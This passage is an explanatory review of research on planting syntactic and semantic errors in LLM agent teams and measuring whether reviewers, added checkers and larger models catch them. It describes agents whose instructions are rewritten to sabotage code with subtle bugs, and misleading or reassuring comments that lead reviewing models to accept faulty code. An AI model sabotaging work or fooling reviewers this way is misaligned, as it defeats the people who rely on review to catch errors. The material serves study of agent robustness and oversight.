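# Semantic and Syntactic Errors Planted in Language-Model Agents' Work, and How Often Reviewers Catch Them

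## Two kinds of error and how their detection is measured

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools such as a web search or a code interpreter. Developers also combine agents into teams, called multi-agent systems in the research literature, in which agents with different roles pass messages to one another until they finish a shared task. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several teams, including MetaGPT and Camel. MetaGPT imitates a software company with five agents, including a product manager, an engineer that writes the code and a test engineer that delivers the final result. Camel has only two agents, a "User" that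 gives instructions and an "Assistant" that carries them out. In most teams, all the agents run on the same language model, called the backbone, and differ only in their instructions.

An agent that receives a piece of work can act as a reviewer by objecting to it. Models outside any team also act as reviewers when they grade answers or check scientific papers. Researchers test reviewers by planting known errors in the work and seeing whether they catch them. Many researchers distinguish errors that break the form of the work, such as a missing bracket, from errors that leave the form intact but make the content wrong. Reviewers usually catch the first kind more often, though not in every experiment.

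### Why experimenters plant errors

Nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in ordinary work. An expert can check whether a reviewer's objections are right, but a mistake the reviewer misses goes unnoticed unless someone else finds it.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tests a checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. It measures the checker's precision, meaning the share of its objections that are right, and its recall, meaning the share of all the mistakes in a paper that it finds. To measure precision, people reviewed 316 objections the checker had raised about real papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. Measuring recall required planted mistakes, so the team put 90 into copies of five papers that members had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them on average.

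Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, rejected human reviews as a yardstick because they vary so widely in quality, and instead planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Engineers have long done the same to hardware and software, a practice called fault injection, to provoke rare failures without waiting for them. Planting errors also lets researchers run the same task once with the error and once without it, which is rarely possible with natural errors.

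Planted errors may not look like the ones that people and models make unprompted, and even if each one is realistic, the proportions of different kinds may be wrong. Litvak regards this as the most important limitation of the benchmark. A reviewer that finds 60% of planted errors could find a larger or smaller share of natural ones.

### Errors of form and errors of meaning

A syntactic error breaks the rules of a language or format. A semantic error is a mistake of meaning in work that follows those rules. A short Python function that adds up a list of prices shows the difference.

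```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for i in range(0, len(prices)):
        result = result + prices[i]
    return result
```

Python numbers the positions in a list from 0, so the loop visits every price. For the list `[5, 2, 3]` the function returns 10. The next version lacks the colon at the end of the third line:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for i in range(0, len(prices))
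        result = result + prices[i]
    return result
```

This version does not run. Python 3.10 and later versions name the missing character in the error message, `SyntaxError: expected ':'`, as LWN's *Improved error reporting for CPython 3.10—and beyond* describes. The parser, which checks a program's form, can find this error without any information about what the function is for.

In the last version the colon is back, but the loop starts at 1:

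```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for i in range(1, len(prices)):
        result = result + prices[i]
    return result
```

This version runs, prints no warning and returns 5 for `[5, 2, 3]`, because it skips the first price. For `[0, 2, 3]` it correctly returns 5, as the original does, so a test using that list would miss the error. The altered line would be correct if the task were to add up everything after the first entry, so a reviewer can identify the error only by comparing the code with what the task requires. Huang and colleagues make the same point with a loop that should start at 1 or at 0.

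However, they define syntactic errors as mistakes that violate "logical or factual correctness", which sounds more like a definition of semantic errors. Their instructions to the model that wrote the errors are clearer. For syntactic errors they asked for faults such as a missing colon, missing parentheses or a misspelling, and for semantic errors they asked for code that produces wrong results. The errors they planted therefore fit the ordinary meaning of the two terms fairly well.

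### Where the distinction blurs

Prose has no equivalent of the Python parser. Writing "recieve" in a report is a syntactic error in the sense that it breaks a spelling rule, but the report still opens and the sentence still makes sense. A reviewer may notice the error and decide it isn't worth mentioning.

A misspelling in a program can have different effects. Suppose the fourth line of the function reads `reslut = result + prices[i]`. Python creates a new variable called `reslut`, `result` stays at 0, and the function returns 0 for every list. This error is semantic even though a typo caused it, because the program is well formed but its meaning is wrong. If the typo is in the last line instead, as `return reslut`, the program parses but crashes when it reaches the undefined name. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* classifies such crashes as exceptions, separate from syntax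 errors. In JavaScript, the effect can depend on a setting. According to MDN's *Strict mode*, assigning to a mistyped variable silently creates a new one in the ordinary mode but stops the program in strict mode.

Agents face a similar problem when they call tools. To use a weather service, an agent writes a request in a fixed format, often JSON, that names the function and supplies its arguments. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) plant two kinds of fault in such requests. One damages the format, for example by removing a bracket. The other changes an argument but keeps its type, for example by swapping the coordinates of a location. The swapped coordinates are still numbers, and if they describe a real place, the service returns a valid forecast for the wrong place. This second fault is semantic, even though it occurs in formal code.

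Software can now prevent many formatting errors before a reviewer sees them. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes a model's output follow a JSON schema, a template that lists the required fields and their types but does not ensure that the values are correct. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Llama and Mistral models already wrote well-formed tool calls, and imposing a schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of calls with a valid format, function name and argument types that a benchmark's scorer rejected because some values were wrong.

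### How an error gets into the work

One way to plant an error is to have a program intercept one agent's message, change it, and pass the altered version to the next agent. Huang and colleagues do this with a tool called AutoInject. The experimenters know exactly what they changed, and the agent that wrote the message keeps its normal instructions. A simple script can often produce syntactic errors, such as a missing bracket, without a language model. For semantic errors, Jia and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite the content so that it still read smoothly.

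Experimenters can also change an agent's instructions so that it produces the errors itself. This more closely resembles a badly designed or malicious teammate, but it gives experimenters much less control. When Huang and colleagues told a GPT-3.5 agent to put syntax errors in 20% of its lines of code, the actual share averaged 1.56%. With a target of 40%, the average was 9.49%, and individual results ranged from none to about 90%. Jia and colleagues also use altered instructions to weaken the reviewer, by telling an agent to trust everything a teammate sends.

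Researchers usually plant errors in papers and reports by editing a finished document. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose changes to the source text of a scientific paper, and an automatic check accepts or rejects each change. They keep an unaltered copy of every paper for comparison. Litvak also deletes passages, such as a sentence explaining how a study's main measure was calculated. The remaining text is well formed and every sentence may be true, but the reader can no longer judge the result.

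All these methods assume that a planted error really is an error. This is easy to confirm for a missing colon. But a model trying to make a claim false may instead produce an odd but defensible claim, and a reviewer that correctly doesn't flag it then gets a lower score. Litvak spot-checked the planted errors but did not verify all 100 by hand.

### Noticing, objecting, repairing and succeeding

Suppose a teammate receives the version of `total` that skips the first price. The teammate may notice the error and may report it. Someone may then repair the loop, and the team may deliver a correct program. Studies often treat these four outcomes as one, although any of them can happen without the next.

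Noticing is the hardest to observe, because researchers can usually only infer it from what the reviewer writes or does. A teammate may fix the loop without mentioning the error, or describe the error precisely to a coder that ignores the message. The team may fix the loop and still fail because of an unrelated bug. It may also succeed without anyone noticing the error, for example if a later agent rewrites the whole function.

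Which outcome a study records depends largely on its design. The experiments on scientific papers record whether the written review points out the planted error. Huang and colleagues record whether the team's final result is correct. Jia and colleagues look at the steps in between, with three ratios:

- occurrence rate = tasks in which the system reacts to the fault ÷ all tasks with an injected fault
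- local success rate = tasks in which the reaction fixes the fault ÷ tasks in which the system reacts
- success rate = tasks that end in success ÷ tasks in which the system reacts

If a team reacts in 40 of 100 tasks, fixes the fault in 30 of those 40 and completes 24 of the 40, the three rates are 40%, 75% and 60%. The last two differ because fixing the fault was not always enough to complete the task. The first rate counts a reaction only if the system both detects something abnormal and does something about it, so an agent that noticed the fault and carried on regardless would not count.

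### Rates and scores

The most direct measure of a reviewer is its detection rate:

detection rate = injected errors that the reviewer points out ÷ all injected errors

This is recall on the planted errors. Someone has to decide whether a comment such as "the totals look odd" counts as pointing out a particular error. Bianchi and colleagues read the checker's reports themselves. Zubeldia and colleagues give each review to three language models from different companies and take the majority verdict, with a further check against the full paper when the verdict is split or uncertain.

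A detection rate means little without some measure of false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues use the reviewer's objections to the unaltered copies:

false-positive rate = wrong objections to unaltered work ÷ all objections to unaltered work

In a hypothetical test, two reviewers check ten reports of 50 sentences each. Each report has an unaltered copy and a copy with one injected error, and the unaltered copies contain five genuine mistakes in total. One reviewer objects to every sentence, while the other objects only to some.

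| | Flags everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Injected errors pointed out | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 70% |
| Wrong objections to unaltered copies | 495 of 500 | 2 of 6 |
| False-positive rate | 99% | 33% |

The first reviewer flags every sentence in the report, so it has a perfect detection rate but is useless. Real systems are far less extreme, but false positives are still a practical concern. Litvak did not measure them, but noted that the systems that caught more errors tended to write more comments. The number of comments on the ten papers ranged from 125 to 704.

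The false-positive rate can mislead too. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 longer and more detailed instructions for reviewing machine-learning papers, its false positives on the unaltered copies fell from 12 to 9, but its total objections fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from about 9% to 13%. If the unaltered work is flawless, like the original `total` function, even a single objection produces a rate of 100%. Many statisticians use the same term instead for the share of correct items that a reviewer flags. By that definition, the selective reviewer in the table has a rate of about 0.4%, since it wrongly flags 2 of 495 correct sentences.

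Studies of agent teams often report neither rate. They report a task score:

task score = tasks with a correct final result ÷ all tasks

Researchers usually compare a team's score with injected errors to its score without them. If a team solves 80 of 100 programming problems undisturbed and 60 with errors in its messages, its score has dropped by 20 points. Jia and colleagues instead divide the number of tasks solved with the errors by the number solved without them, which gives 60 ÷ 80, or 75%, and call this the robustness score. Both figures measure how much damage the errors did, but only indirectly whether anyone noticed them, because a team can fail a task after a teammate sees an error and repairs it badly, or solve one in which nobody saw the error but it happened not to matter.

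## Six coding teams given errors of syntax and errors of meaning

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of error. They gave six teams of agents the same programming problems and planted errors in the code that passed between the agents, once with syntactic errors and once with semantic ones. The teams solved an average of 64.73% of the problems without planted errors, 47.78% with syntactic errors, and 39.15% with semantic errors. Much of the difference between the syntactic and semantic results comes from a single team.

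The comparison of the two error types used an old model, GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues first reported the comparison in *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents* (2024). The revised version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, adds GPT-4o only to other parts of the study. With GPT-3.5 and no planted errors, MetaGPT solved half of the problems. In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a similar chain of agents around Qwen 3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and that chain solved 97.56%.

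### The teams and their task

The six teams differ in who talks to whom. In a linear team, messages travel one way down a chain. In a flat team, the agents talk back and forth as equals. A hierarchical team combines the two, usually with a higher-level agent that chooses or judges while the others discuss.

| Team | Structure | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | Product manager, architect, project manager, engineer, test engineer |
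| Self-collaboration | Linear | Analyst that plans, coder that writes, tester that reports problems |
| Camel | Flat | User that instructs, Assistant that writes the code |
| SPP (Solo Performance Prompting) | Flat | One model playing three personas |
| MAD (Multi-Agent Debate) | Hierarchical | Two debaters and a judge |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | Four agents, with experts recruited to suit the task |

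These labels are approximate. Huang and colleagues class the second team as linear, although it contains a loop. In the design described by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) in *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT*, the code goes back to the coder whenever the tester finds a problem, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The task was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems written by hand. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. In one, the function must go through a list of deposits and withdrawals and report whether the balance ever falls below zero. Tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, check whether the function works. A team's score is the percentage of problems for which its final code passes, so each problem is worth about 0.6 points.

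Huang and colleagues made one agent in each team faulty at a time. They chose an agent that does the work itself, such as the one that writes the code, and did not warn the others.

### How AutoInject damages the code

AutoInject, the tool that intercepts and changes messages, works in five steps:

1. The experimenters choose the task, the faulty agent and the type of error. They also set two rates: the share of the agent's messages to alter, and the share of lines to alter within each of those messages.
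2. When the agent sends a message, AutoInject selects it with a probability equal to the first rate. It never selects the team's final result, because the team would then have no chance to recover.
3. It picks lines from the selected message until it reaches the second rate.
4. It sends each of these lines to a language model, along with a description of the task and the type of error wanted, and the model returns a faulty version.
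5. It puts the faulty lines in place of the originals and passes the message on.

By default the first rate is 1.0 and the second is 0.2, so a ten-line function reaches the next agent with two bad lines, as does every later draft except the final one. If a teammate spots an error and asks for a correction, AutoInject damages the corrected code too, because it is another message from the faulty agent. The team can recover only if a different agent repairs the code or the faulty agent's work is correct in the final result.

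The two injection prompts are a better guide to the errors than the paper's own definitions. For syntactic errors, the model should "be creative" but must keep the line's indentation. This rules out a whole class of syntax errors, since Python uses indentation to mark where a loop or function ends. For semantic errors, every altered line must produce a wrong result. Neither prompt includes an instruction to make the errors hard to spot.

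Huang and colleagues also use "syntactic" loosely in an experiment where agents built a Snake game. They applied the term to two injected faults, a missing command to start the graphics library and a drawing area of the wrong size. Both faults stopped the game from running but left the code well formed. The errors in the main comparison follow the prompt more closely, though some of the misspellings probably produced code that parsed and then crashed or returned wrong answers.

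To see what AutoInject produced, the team sorted 80 of its errors into categories:

| Category | Errors |
|---|---|
| Indexing and range, such as a loop that is off by one | 23 |
| Mathematical | 20 |
| Logical, such as an inverted condition | 12 |
| Output and formatting | 9 |
| Infinite loops | 6 |
| Function calls and runtime handling | 6 |
| Wrong starting values | 4 |

None of these categories covers broken syntax, so the sample seems to describe the semantic errors. More than half of the errors are slips in counting or arithmetic, like the loop in `total` that skips the first price. But some would be hard to overlook if anyone ran the program, because an infinite loop never finishes and a bad function call often crashes.

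Other alterations may have done no harm. Huang and colleagues also applied AutoInject to a lone GPT-3.5 agent, presumably with semantic errors, as in their other main results. Its score fell from 58.41% to 15.24%, about a quarter of what it had been. With no teammates to help it, the agent should have scored close to zero if every altered line had made the function wrong. Some of the changes probably made no difference to the results, or caused mistakes that the tests didn't cover. A syntax error such as a missing colon can't be harmless, because the program doesn't run and fails every test.

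### The scores

These are the scores for all six teams, in percent, with the difference between the two error types in the last column:

| Team | No errors | Semantic errors | Syntactic errors | Syntactic minus semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 50.00 | 26.80 | 29.30 | +2.50 |
| Self-collaboration | 76.20 | 40.90 | 75.60 | +34.70 |
| Camel | 62.20 | 29.27 | 42.70 | +13.43 |
| SPP | 65.20 | 34.80 | 28.70 | −6.10 |
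| MAD | 62.20 | 53.70 | 67.10 | +13.40 |
| AgentVerse | 72.60 | 49.40 | 43.30 | −6.10 |
| **Average** | **64.73** | **39.15** | **47.78** | **+8.63** |

On average, semantic errors lowered the teams' scores by 25.6 points and syntactic errors by about 17. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training on large amounts of code, in which broken syntax is rare and stands out.

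Semantic errors did more harm in four of the six teams, and syntactic errors did more harm in the other two, SPP and AgentVerse. This split is weak evidence by itself that semantic errors are more harmful. If the type of error made no difference, and each team were equally likely to show either result, semantic errors would appear more harmful in at least four teams about a third of the time.

The size of the differences says more than the count, and here Self-collaboration dominates. Its gap of 34.7 points is two-thirds of the total for all six teams. Without it, the averages are:

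- semantic: (26.80 + 29.27 + 34.80 + 53.70 + 49.40) ÷ 5 = 38.79
- syntactic: (29.30 + 42.70 + 28.70 + 67.10 + 43.30) ÷ 5 = 42.22

The gap shrinks from 8.6 points to 3.4. Leaving out MAD as well brings the averages to 35.07 and 36.00, less than a point apart. The gap shrinks because these are the teams with the largest gaps, and leaving out SPP and AgentVerse instead would widen it to 16 points. With only six teams, the average depends heavily on which ones the experimenters chose.

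Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. MetaGPT solved four more problems with syntactic errors than with semantic ones. The difference was ten problems in SPP and in AgentVerse, 22 in Camel and in MAD, and 57 in Self-collaboration. A score near 30% on 164 problems has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Comparing scores on the same problems narrows that margin, but MetaGPT's result is still best read as no difference. Self-collaboration's gap is far too large to be due to chance.

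### Did a compiler or a model catch the syntax errors?

Self-collaboration solved 125 problems with no planted errors, 124 with syntactic errors and 67 with semantic errors. Huang and colleagues attribute the small effect of syntactic errors to an external compiler that Self-collaboration uses to make sure its code runs. Python compiles a program before running it, so its parser will always find a missing colon, however weak the team's language models are.

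The parser also helps with the repair, because its error message usually points to the faulty line. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) found that giving models access to a compiler cut syntax errors by 75.5% and references to undefined names by 86.8%. The error messages for both identified the line and the fault, so the agent could correct them directly. Mistakes such as writing in the wrong programming language fell by only 43.6%. A compiler does not report an error when a loop starts at 1 instead of 0.

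If this explanation is right, Self-collaboration's result has little to do with how well language models review code, because the parser detected the errors and the coder only had to follow its directions.

But Dong and colleagues describe the tester in Self-collaboration as a language model that reads the code, predicts how tests would turn out and writes a report. They say they chose this design to avoid introducing a compiler and running test cases. If Huang and colleagues tested that version, GPT-3.5 caught almost every syntax error just by reading the code, and Self-collaboration would be the best evidence in the table that models detect such errors.

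The two papers do not resolve the conflict. Huang and colleagues say they kept each system as its developers released it, so the released software may run code even though the article describes a simulation. A compiler seems the likelier explanation. Camel's User agent also ran on GPT-3.5 and could ask for corrections, yet Camel's score fell from 62.2% to 42.7% with syntactic errors. It would therefore be surprising if the same model, acting as a tester, had caught almost all such errors.

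Averaging Self-collaboration with the other teams probably mixes two kinds of reviewer. When coding agents run their own programs, running the code checks it, whether or not their teammates notice an error.

### Why errors improved one team's score

MAD solved 102 problems when no errors were planted and 110 when syntactic errors were. Errors did it little harm because the judge sees code from two debaters, only one of which is faulty, and can choose the other's version, though this doesn't explain why the score went up.

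Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first, which they call double checking, is that an obvious error leads a teammate to ask for the code again, and the rewrite also removes existing mistakes. In their conference slides, they write that "more errors make existing ones more visible". The second applies to debates, where debaters that run on the same model can get stuck repeating the same arguments, and a large error may interrupt the repetition.

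One example of double checking involves a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The first draft wrongly returned 0 for the first number in the sequence. AutoInject then changed the next branch to handle the third number instead of the second. The other agent objected to the injected change but did not mention the earlier mistake. The first agent corrected both errors when it rewrote the function.

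The teammate in this example pointed out one error, but the team fixed two. Anyone looking only at the final code would credit the team with catching a mistake that no agent had mentioned.

The example is only suggestive evidence for why MAD improved, though, because it comes from Camel and the injected error was semantic, in code that was still well formed. MAD's score with semantic errors fits the explanation better. The team solved 88 problems, 14 fewer than when undisturbed. Semantic errors are usually less conspicuous, so if a fuller check depends on somebody noticing an error, syntactic errors should prompt one more often.

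The improvement may also be luck. For example, if the syntactic errors turned 19 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures, MAD would gain its eight extra problems, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The scores are much stronger evidence that syntactic errors did MAD no serious harm than that they helped.

### Equal detection can produce unequal scores

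The experiment measured task scores and did not count how often teammates pointed out an error. This omission matters more because the two types of error were not equally harmful when nobody repaired them.

A hypothetical team might solve 80 of 100 problems undisturbed and repair half of the errors it receives, whatever their type. With syntactic errors it would solve 40, because the code it failed to repair never runs. If a quarter of the unrepaired semantic errors are harmless, roughly the share that the lone agent's score suggests, the team would solve those 40 plus ten more with semantic errors. Syntactic errors would then appear to do more damage, even though the team is equally good at catching both types.

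This could have happened in SPP and AgentVerse. Their scores were 6.1 points lower with syntactic errors, a smaller gap than in the example, so they may have caught syntactic errors at least as often as semantic ones. By the same reasoning, Camel may be better at catching syntactic errors than its 13-point gap suggests. The lone agent gives only a rough guide to how many errors were harmless, since AutoInject damages a team's code repeatedly. Experimenters could remove much of the problem by testing each altered program and keeping only those that fail.

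The syntactic scores offer one clue about repair, because code with a syntax error can't pass a test. Whenever a team succeeded in that condition, its final code had no syntax errors. MetaGPT succeeded on 48 problems. But McAllister and colleagues say that the last agent in the original MetaGPT chain wrote a report and could not change the engineer's code. The 48 successes are then hard to explain unless many of the attempts to break the code failed.

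Huang and colleagues' closest measure of the teams' reactions was the number of conversation rounds in Camel. Without injected errors, conversations averaged 9.31 rounds when the code passed and 9.79 when it failed. With AutoInject, the averages were 8.89 and 11.57. The longer conversations in failed runs suggest that the agents often kept working on a problem without solving it, perhaps because the User had noticed something was wrong. But these figures don't separate the two types of error, and a long conversation may be about something else. Measuring a detection rate would require reading the messages and checking whether a teammate identified the altered line.

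### Later experiments

No published study seems to have repeated the whole comparison with newer models. McAllister and colleagues also used HumanEval, with ten models from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 families, but planted only errors of meaning. They told the engineer to add subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors and reversed comparisons, and to avoid syntax errors. Jia and colleagues planted faults of both form and content, but in different teams and tasks.

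In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) studied agents that work alone with simulated tools, such as a weather service or a calendar. After the agent wrote its first tool call, a program replaced one argument with a wrong value in the correct format, for example Manchester instead of London. The agent could not reject the change and could detect it only by noticing that the reply was about the wrong city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the change raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call ran without an error message, the increase was 44.7 points.

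Three language models that graded the same answers put the overall increase at only 2.5 points. They had a description of each task but not the correct values, so a fluent report about Manchester could look fine. Gurram also tried three kinds of malformed argument but reported those results only in the accompanying data, and the article does not compare the two types of error.

The closest recent parallel is *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faults in messages between agents. The researchers ran teams on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. The teams used models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Some faults left a message readable but changed its meaning or removed information the next agent needed. Others delayed the message past its deadline or stopped it from arriving. The researchers called a failure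 silent if the team carried on without an immediate sign of trouble and then failed the task.

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Required information missing from a readable message | 76.2% |
| Changed meaning | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request never delivered | 2.3% |
| Evidence never delivered, or message past its deadline | 0% |

These results agree with the usual finding that faults are harder to notice when the work still looks intact. But a lost message is not a syntax error. Ordinary software can detect an overdue reply without a language model, much as a parser detects a missing colon. And nearly three-quarters of the failures that followed a change in meaning were not silent.

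The high figure for missing information also depends on how the researchers defined success. In one task, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The team's final answer was correct, but the researchers counted the task as a failure because the supporting evidence was missing.

Which fault did more damage depended on the task. In teams with a second route for passing on evidence, changed meaning caused 99.6% of shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of software-repair tasks. Missing information caused 53.0% of the shopping tasks and all of the software-repair tasks to fail. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the software tasks requiring explicit evidence for the final decision, whereas in shopping the purchase could already have gone through before the fault occurred. The ranking of error types in the six coding teams comes from HumanEval, which uses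 short functions and automatic tests, and may not hold for other tasks.

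## Error density, reassuring comments, added checkers and model size in coding teams

Huang and colleagues also varied the number of injected errors, all of which were semantic. These experiments again used GPT-3.5 and the 164 HumanEval problems.

### More errors in each message

The table gives the average score of the six teams, in percent, for different settings of AutoInject's two rates. Without errors it was 64.73%.

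| Messages altered | 20% of lines | 40% of lines | 60% of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.57 | 53.05 | 53.75 |
| 40% | 52.94 | not tested | not tested |
| 60% | 47.53 | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | 39.15 | 29.86 | 22.75 |

Huang and colleagues print 48.44 for the first entry in the bottom row, but the six underlying scores average 39.15, the same figure they give for that condition elsewhere.

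When AutoInject altered every message, scores fell with each increase in the share of lines altered. When it altered one message in five, scores fell and then levelled off, and three teams (MetaGPT, Self-collaboration and MAD) did slightly better with 60% of the lines altered than with 40%. Huang and colleagues suggest, as they do for MAD's improvement under syntactic errors, that conspicuous errors lead the other agents to ask for a correction. This could help when only one message in five is altered, because the corrected draft has an 80% chance of arriving intact.

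The improvement is too small to be strong evidence, though. The three teams solved 15 more problems between them and the other three solved eight fewer, a net gain of seven in 984 attempts. MetaGPT gained the most, but McAllister and colleagues report that the last agent in that chain could not change the code. When every message was altered, the same step lowered scores by seven points, so with a fifth of the messages altered one might expect a fall of only a point or two, which random variation could hide.

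The earlier fall, from 60.57% to 53.05%, is mostly due to Self-collaboration, which dropped from 68.29% to 39.02%. Camel and AgentVerse barely moved.

Huang and colleagues conclude that sending more faulty messages does more harm than putting more errors in each one. Their results support this when about 12% of all lines were altered. Teams averaged 47.53% when AutoInject altered 20% of the lines in 60% of the messages, and 53.75% when it altered 60% of the lines in 20% of the messages. But when it altered about 8% of all lines, the two ways of spreading the errors gave almost identical scores, 52.94% and 53.05%.

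Tests of single reviewers help to explain why higher error density can either help or hurt detection. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, had a model plant one, three, five or nine security flaws in long source files, then asked five models to list the kinds of flaw in each file. In C files, Llama 3.3 found 94.4% of the flaws when there was one and 46.4% when there were nine. That is about four of the nine, so the model was more likely to object to something in files with nine flaws but much less likely to find everything. Python was an exception, with 51.1% found in files with one flaw and 59.4% in files with nine. Some of the missed flaws may never have been added to the code, since the planting model had to add all of a file's flaws in a single rewrite.

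Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Stop at One Error?*, report a similar drop for data-science programs. GPT-4o located the faulty line in 39.0% of programs with one bug but scored 20.3% on programs with several. But the second score appears to count a program only if every bug in it was found. A reviewer with a 39% chance of finding each bug would find all of them in a program with three bugs only about 6% of the time, so the drop doesn't show that extra bugs made each one harder to find.

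One objection can be enough to start a correction in a team, but the program works only if the team repairs every harmful error. Adding errors makes an objection more likely but a full repair less likely.

### Comments that reassure the reviewer

Programmers write comments to explain their code to other people, and Python ignores them when it runs the program. Huang and colleagues found that teams which had questioned faulty code accepted it once it had a comment that the bug had been corrected. They report this for all six teams but give only one example and no count. They think the models give natural language priority over code.

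*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which involved two of the same researchers, tested this idea on a larger scale by asking 17 models to predict what short Python programs would return. Misleading comments lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 12.0 percentage points on one set of programs and 16.0 on another. GPT-4o fell from 71.3% to 61.4% on the first set and from 64.5% to 45.7% on the second. Misleading text in print statements lowered accuracy about as much, although it has no effect on what a function returns. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Models trained to reason at length before answering were less affected in most of the tests, but they used two to three times as much text to work through the contradictions.

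A model could predict an output wrongly and still notice during a review that something was odd. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to reviewing, in which eight models judged whether pieces of code had security flaws. The researchers kept the code the same but changed the information around it, for example by reporting that an earlier analysis had found it safe or vulnerable. Their measure of susceptibility, which compares a model's verdicts under reassuring and alarming information, averaged 23.5% for reports of earlier analyses.

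The reassuring information made most models less likely to object, by a similar amount for sound and flawed code. Alarming information raised both correct detections and false alarms. Neither kind made the models better at telling good code from bad. The effect on objections was 1.3 to 2 times as large for flaws that a reviewer can find only by working out what the code means as for flaws with a recognizable surface pattern. A likely reason is that reviewers rely more on outside information when the code itself shows no obvious sign of trouble.

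*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested how well two models found design weaknesses in code, such as methods that are too long. The models almost stopped reporting any when the prompt stated that the code had already passed an automatic analysis.

Comments can mislead even when no one intends to deceive. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that comments generally helped models repair programs, but comments generated from the buggy version gave no useful guidance and could mislead the models. An agent that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake in its code and comments.

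Newer models may be harder to fool with misleading comments. Shahriar and colleagues note that recent models have become resilient to such comments inside the code, as opposed to information that comes with it. In an example from McAllister and colleagues, a faulty engineer told to write misleading comments wrote a loop that stopped one step too early, under a comment that described the correct stopping point. A reviewer running on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model still identified the error and gave an input for which the function would fail.

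### The Challenger and the Inspector

Huang and colleagues also tested two ways of helping a team recover. They introduced errors with AutoInject and a second tool, AutoTransform, which rewrites an agent's instructions instead of its messages. AutoTransform has a language model identify the agent's task, list ways to get it subtly wrong, and write new instructions that call for such errors but keep the agent's apparent role.

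The first remedy, the Challenger, is an extra instruction for the agents already in the team. Before doing its own job, an agent must decide whether the message it has received contains deliberate errors. The Inspector is an additional agent that reads every message along with the conversation so far, and rewrites any message in which it finds such errors. These are the scores for Self-collaboration, in percent:

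| Checker | No errors | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Huang and colleagues say that the checkers recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. That figure comes from the AutoTransform column:

- points lost to the faulty agent: 76.2 − 43.3 = 32.9
- points regained with both checkers: 75.0 − 43.3 = 31.7
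- share recovered: 31.7 ÷ 32.9 = 96.4%

With AutoInject, the two checkers together recovered 32.9 of the 35.3 points lost, or 93.2%. Used alone, the Inspector recovered more than the Challenger with AutoTransform but less with AutoInject.

Self-collaboration already had a tester whose job was to find problems, and the team still lost 33 points or more. The added checkers may have helped partly because they were warned. The Challenger is told that a "vicious agent" is taking part and will deliberately produce wrong results, and the Inspector is told that there may be such agents. Members of an ordinary team don't get this warning. Huang and colleagues did not test the same checkers with a plain request to look for mistakes, so their results can't separate the effect of a second look from the effect of the warning. Both checkers are also asked about deliberate errors, and a reviewer that takes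 this literally might let an unintentional mistake pass.

On work without injected errors, the Challenger alone lowered the score from 76.2% to 74.6%, a loss of two or three problems. A difference that small could be chance, and the other two arrangements scored slightly higher than the team without checkers. Still, wrongly warning agents about a saboteur could well lead them to reject good code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that even without such a warning, models became too strict and often rejected correct programs when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Most false alarms also don't show up in a task score, because a needless rewrite doesn't lower the score if the new version works.

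### Larger models as saboteurs and as checkers

McAllister and colleagues tested a checker that was not warned about a saboteur. In their chain of agents, modelled on MetaGPT, a quality-assurance (QA) engineer is told to review the finished code for correctness and write a report. It cannot run the code. In the basic version, no agent acts on the report. A second version adds a sixth agent, the Fixer, which rewrites the code whenever the QA engineer reports a problem.

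Each agent works once, and all the agents in a chain run on the same model. The table gives each model's size in billions of parameters (B), the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the scores in percent:

| Model | Honest engineer, no Fixer | Faulty engineer, no Fixer | Faulty engineer, with Fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 0.27B | 9.15 | 9.15 | 9.15 |
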